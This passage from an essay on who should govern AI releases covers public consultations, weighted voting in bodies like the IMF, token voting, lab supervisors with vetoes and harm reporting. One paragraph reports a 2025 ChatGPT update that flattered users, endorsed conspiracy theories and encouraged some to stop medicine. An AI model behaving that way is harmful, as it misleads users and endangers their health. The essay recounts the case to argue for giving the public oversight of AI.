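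Almost none of the people whom the data centre's AI would affect had a say. A software developer in India might lose work to a system that runs in Arizona, and a patient in Kenya might benefit from it, but neither can vote in Tucson. The councillors were deciding about land and water, so their electorate suited that decision better than it would suit one about which AI systems a company may release.

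### Asking the public for advice

Some AI companies have asked samples of the public how their systems should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training an AI model. Participants in this experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, could propose principles and vote on other people's. Allen and colleagues report that a model trained on the results showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's standard principles.

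The project used software to sort participants into groups with similar opinions, and it favoured principles that had support in every group. It scored each principle by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed with it. Suppose one group has 80 people and another has 20. A principle supported by 90 per cent of the large group and 30 per cent of the small group has 78 supporters and a score of 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. A principle supported by 70 per cent of each group has only 70 supporters but a score of 0.49.

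This method gives a small group as much influence as a large one, so each member of the small group has more influence. But it identifies groups by their opinions, not by how much they could lose. A minority that disagreed about an AI model's tone would get the same protection as one whose members feared for their jobs.

In a similar exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers from its models. It compared their views with its own rules for model behaviour and adopted some changes, which it selected itself.

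Meta has held larger discussions with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) reports that two forums over two years brought together 1,500 people from six countries. Participants received briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. They were generally open to many uses of chatbots as long as people were properly informed. The lab also announced a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal.

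Siu, who helps run the lab, argues that voluntary experiments are not enough and that governments should encourage companies to consult the public regularly. Allen and colleagues likewise conclude that AI companies have explored such methods without meaningfully adopting them, and have little incentive to give up control. These exercises also mostly concerned how a model should behave, a narrower question than whether to release it.

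Random samples can also miss the people with the most at stake. If one adult in a thousand could suffer a very large loss from a release, a random sample of 1,000 adults would contain one such person on average, and none 37 per cent of the time. The organisers could include more people at risk, as the organisers of the Australian poll on reconciliation did with Indigenous people, but they would first need to know who was at risk.

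### Votes for countries

An international body could decide on AI systems whose effects cross borders. In the UN General Assembly, for example, each state has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

There is an egalitarian argument for giving countries equal votes. If everyone in a country always wanted the same thing, each person would get their way exactly when their country did, so equal votes for countries would give everyone in the world the same chance of getting their way. Votes in proportion to population would maximise the total benefit. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, attributes both results to Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens. The egalitarian argument is weak for AI, because the same release can enrich investors and put workers out of jobs within one country.

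The IMF, which lends to countries in financial difficulty, gives more votes to larger economies. Each of its 191 members receives the same number of basic votes, plus one for every 100,000 units of its quota, measured in the IMF's own unit of account. The formula that guides quotas weights the size of a country's economy at 50 per cent, its openness at 30 per cent, its economic variability at 15 per cent and its reserves at 5 per cent.

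Economic variability is the part of this formula that comes closest to measuring exposure, since unstable economies are more likely to need help, but it counts for much less than economic size. The United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes and India 2.63 per cent, so Americans have more than 25 times as many votes per person as Indians. Petróczy cites research finding that the system marginalises developing countries, especially those with large debts, though they may depend most on the IMF's decisions.

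Voting power differs from these weights and depends on how many votes a decision needs. The table gives Petróczy's figures for the Banzhaf index as each country's share of the total.

| | United States | Japan | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 2.63% |
| Share of power when 50% must agree | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 2.43% |
| Share of power when 85% must agree | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.73% |

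When a proposal needs 50 per cent of the votes to pass, the United States has far more power than its voting weight suggests, because it can tip the balance between many smaller countries. When a proposal needs 85 per cent, few combinations of members reach the threshold, and most of those only just reach it, so losing almost any large member would defeat the proposal.

Although the figures in the last row are equal, the United States can block such a decision alone, while Japan, China and India each need allies. Without the United States, all the other members together have 83.51 per cent of the votes, which is not enough to pass it.

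Petróczy calculates that voting power would match voting weights most closely if decisions needed 58 or 59 per cent of the votes. With a 58 per cent threshold, the United States would have 16.93 per cent of the power. But only about 26 per cent of possible combinations of members could pass a proposal, compared with about half under a simple majority. An international AI body that set its weights carefully but chose its threshold by habit could distribute power very differently from how its founders intended.

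Another reform would require two majorities, one of member states and one of weighted votes, so that neither a few large countries nor many small ones could pass a decision alone. It would also make decisions harder to pass. That would favour caution if the body had to approve each AI release, but it would favour developers if releases could go ahead unless the body stopped them.

In 2025, the research organisation Forethought proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to develop very advanced AI. Intelsat, an international organisation, built a worldwide satellite communications network from the 1960s onwards. Members had more votes the more they invested in the network and used it. The American member began with 61 per cent of the votes, and its share fell as other countries used the network more.

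Whether votes are weighted by investment or by use could matter a great deal. Suppose three countries, F, G and H, run an AI project together. F provides 60 per cent of the money and accounts for 30 per cent of the use, G provides 20 per cent of the money and 45 per cent of the use is its own, and H accounts for the remaining 20 and 25 per cent. F decides everything if votes follow investment, but any two countries can outvote the third if votes follow use.

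Use is probably the better measure of who benefits, but it misses people harmed by other countries' use of AI. A satellite network did little harm to people who never made an international call. But a country could lose export orders because of an AI system it had neither invested in nor used, and it would have no votes. The Intelsat model may still be useful because rich countries are more likely to join a project that gives them influence in return for their money. To match votes to exposure, it would need to set aside an additional share of votes for countries at risk.

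### Votes for token holders

Bittensor, a blockchain network for training AI on many separate computers, makes some decisions by token-weighted vote. Allen and colleagues say this method is meant to give more power to people with a larger stake in a project, but that it concentrates power wherever wealth is concentrated. In 2022, the analysis company Chainalysis examined ten major blockchain projects and found that fewer than 1 per cent of token holders had 90 per cent of the voting power.

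Low turnout can concentrate power further. If the owners of only 10 per cent of a project's tokens vote, the owners of just over 5 per cent can decide the result. People can also buy tokens or votes before an important decision.

Projects have tried several remedies. Besides quadratic voting, some use conviction voting, in which a vote gains weight the longer its owner has held the tokens. This makes it harder to buy influence quickly but slows responses to urgent problems. Others let people delegate their votes, which can increase participation but can also give a few well-known delegates enormous influence. Some have a small council that can overturn a vote if it suspects fraud, which protects the project but leaves the final decision to a few people.

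A blockchain can carry out some decisions automatically, such as paying money from a shared fund, but it can't yet do this for decisions about training an advanced AI model. Allen and colleagues explain that voters would need proof that the developer had trained the model the way they voted for, and current methods are far from providing this for the most advanced systems. Token votes could therefore be binding on how a project spends its money but only advisory on how it trains its model.

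### Proposals for sharing control

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer et al., 2026) proposes that the people an AI system affects make collective decisions throughout its development. They would first decide whether anyone should build it for a particular purpose. They could also help choose its training data, its goals and the tests it must pass, and help judge whether it has passed them.

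People who decide on tests in advance may have to agree on a number. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using the median answer, which limits the effect of extreme or dishonest answers. Suppose the five people in the office must agree on the highest error rate they will accept from the AI system. A would accept 0.1 per cent, B 1 per cent, C 2 per cent, D 3 per cent and E 5 per cent, so the median is 2 per cent.

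The same method works with weights. If A has a weight of 3 and the others each have a weight of 1, A and B together have 4 of the 7 votes, so the weighted median is 1 per cent. A can't lower it further by claiming to accept no errors at all, because the median depends on the order of the answers, not on how extreme they are. A could still gain by exaggerating a claim to extra weight, so the office would have to settle the weights separately.

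Bachmann and colleagues leave the choice of weights open. They doubt that an AI system should always treat everyone's preferences alike, since it may affect some people more than others. They point out that a system that ignores everyone treats them all equally. They suggest that people settle the weights democratically at each stage, perhaps through a council that takes expert advice. But someone must still decide who sits on the council and how to count its members' votes.

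The Democracy Levels framework by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues distinguishes degrees of public involvement, from minimal consultation to substantial control. Most of the public exercises run by AI companies belong near the lower end, because the companies could ignore the results. Moving up the scale would give participants more power, but it wouldn't by itself settle how much power each participant should have.

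Another approach is to give someone a veto. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that outsiders can usually question or criticise an AI laboratory but can't stop it. They propose an independent supervisor inside each laboratory, paid from a fund that all participating laboratories contribute to. The supervisor would first raise concerns with a named senior employee, then the board, then an independent body. If these steps failed, the supervisor could stop certain actions, such as very large training runs or releases of models above a set level of capability.

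Rosenbacke and colleagues want supervisors whom the laboratory can neither pay nor dismiss. OpenAI's nonprofit already has a similar power over releases, but it would struggle to pass their test of independence. When the restructuring took effect, it owned about a quarter of the company, and nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board.

They also want a named person to take responsibility for every important decision. Jain explained publicly why OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but explaining a decision is different from being responsible for it. Under their proposal, a record would show who made each decision, who challenged it beforehand and whether the challenge changed anything.

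A veto is useful only if people can use it in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask laboratories to publish how long they take to build each system and how long an independent team takes to check it. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised activity in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A supervisor with a veto would not have helped during those two months unless someone had recognised the danger sooner.

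For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask laboratories only to publish this information, because one laboratory can do that without waiting for the others. A contract, and later a law, would give the supervisor real power. The supervisor's veto, like other vetoes, would protect people whom a release might harm better than people whom a delay might harm. A seriously ill person couldn't use it to make a laboratory release a system that might speed up medical research.

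People could also influence an AI system after its release by reporting harm from it. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a way to do this so that an organisation can look for patterns in the reports and act on them. They argue that a vote before release is not enough, because democratic control requires that people can withdraw their consent.

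Dai and colleagues' main example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. Users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking medicine. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suspect that the complaints succeeded partly because they were easy to share and often funny. Reports around the same time of severe mental health crises linked to ChatGPT did not lead to such decisive public action.

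A formal reporting system would depend less on what spreads online, but it would still need to consider how serious each harm was. If it only counted reports, a hundred complaints about an irritating tone would outweigh five about ruined lives. It could also miss people who didn't know an AI system had affected them, such as applicants a company rejected automatically. But good reports could show which groups a system harms most, which must be known before votes can be weighted by stakes.

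### The case against more participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that many of these decisions don't need the public approval that laws do, and that elected governments can already regulate the rest. He also warns that participation takes time and money, which can create new injustices, and that the public may overlook moral problems. He would rather make the government agencies that oversee AI more democratic.

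The time required is a serious objection to asking everyone about everything. If 100 million people each spent ten minutes on one decision, they would spend about 1,900 years in total. A forum of 1,000 people meeting for two eight-hour days would spend less than two. This is a good reason to use small forums, and to hold them only when a decision could seriously affect people's lives.

Defenders of participation also have answers to the worry that the public will overlook things. Siu, who has organised hundreds of deliberative polls, says that discussion makes people better informed and better able to weigh competing aims. Bachmann and colleagues would let organisations with technical expertise represent the public where a question is too specialised. As the ChatGPT update showed, users sometimes notice problems that a developer's tests have missed.

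Himmelreich's preference for existing institutions is most persuasive when a decision affects only one democracy. Its citizens can vote for a government that regulates AI, and a well-run agency may protect a small group better than a public vote would. But people abroad have no vote in those institutions, however much they have at stake. Their governments may be able to ban a system at home, but they can't stop a company from releasing it elsewhere, where others may use it to compete with or attack them.
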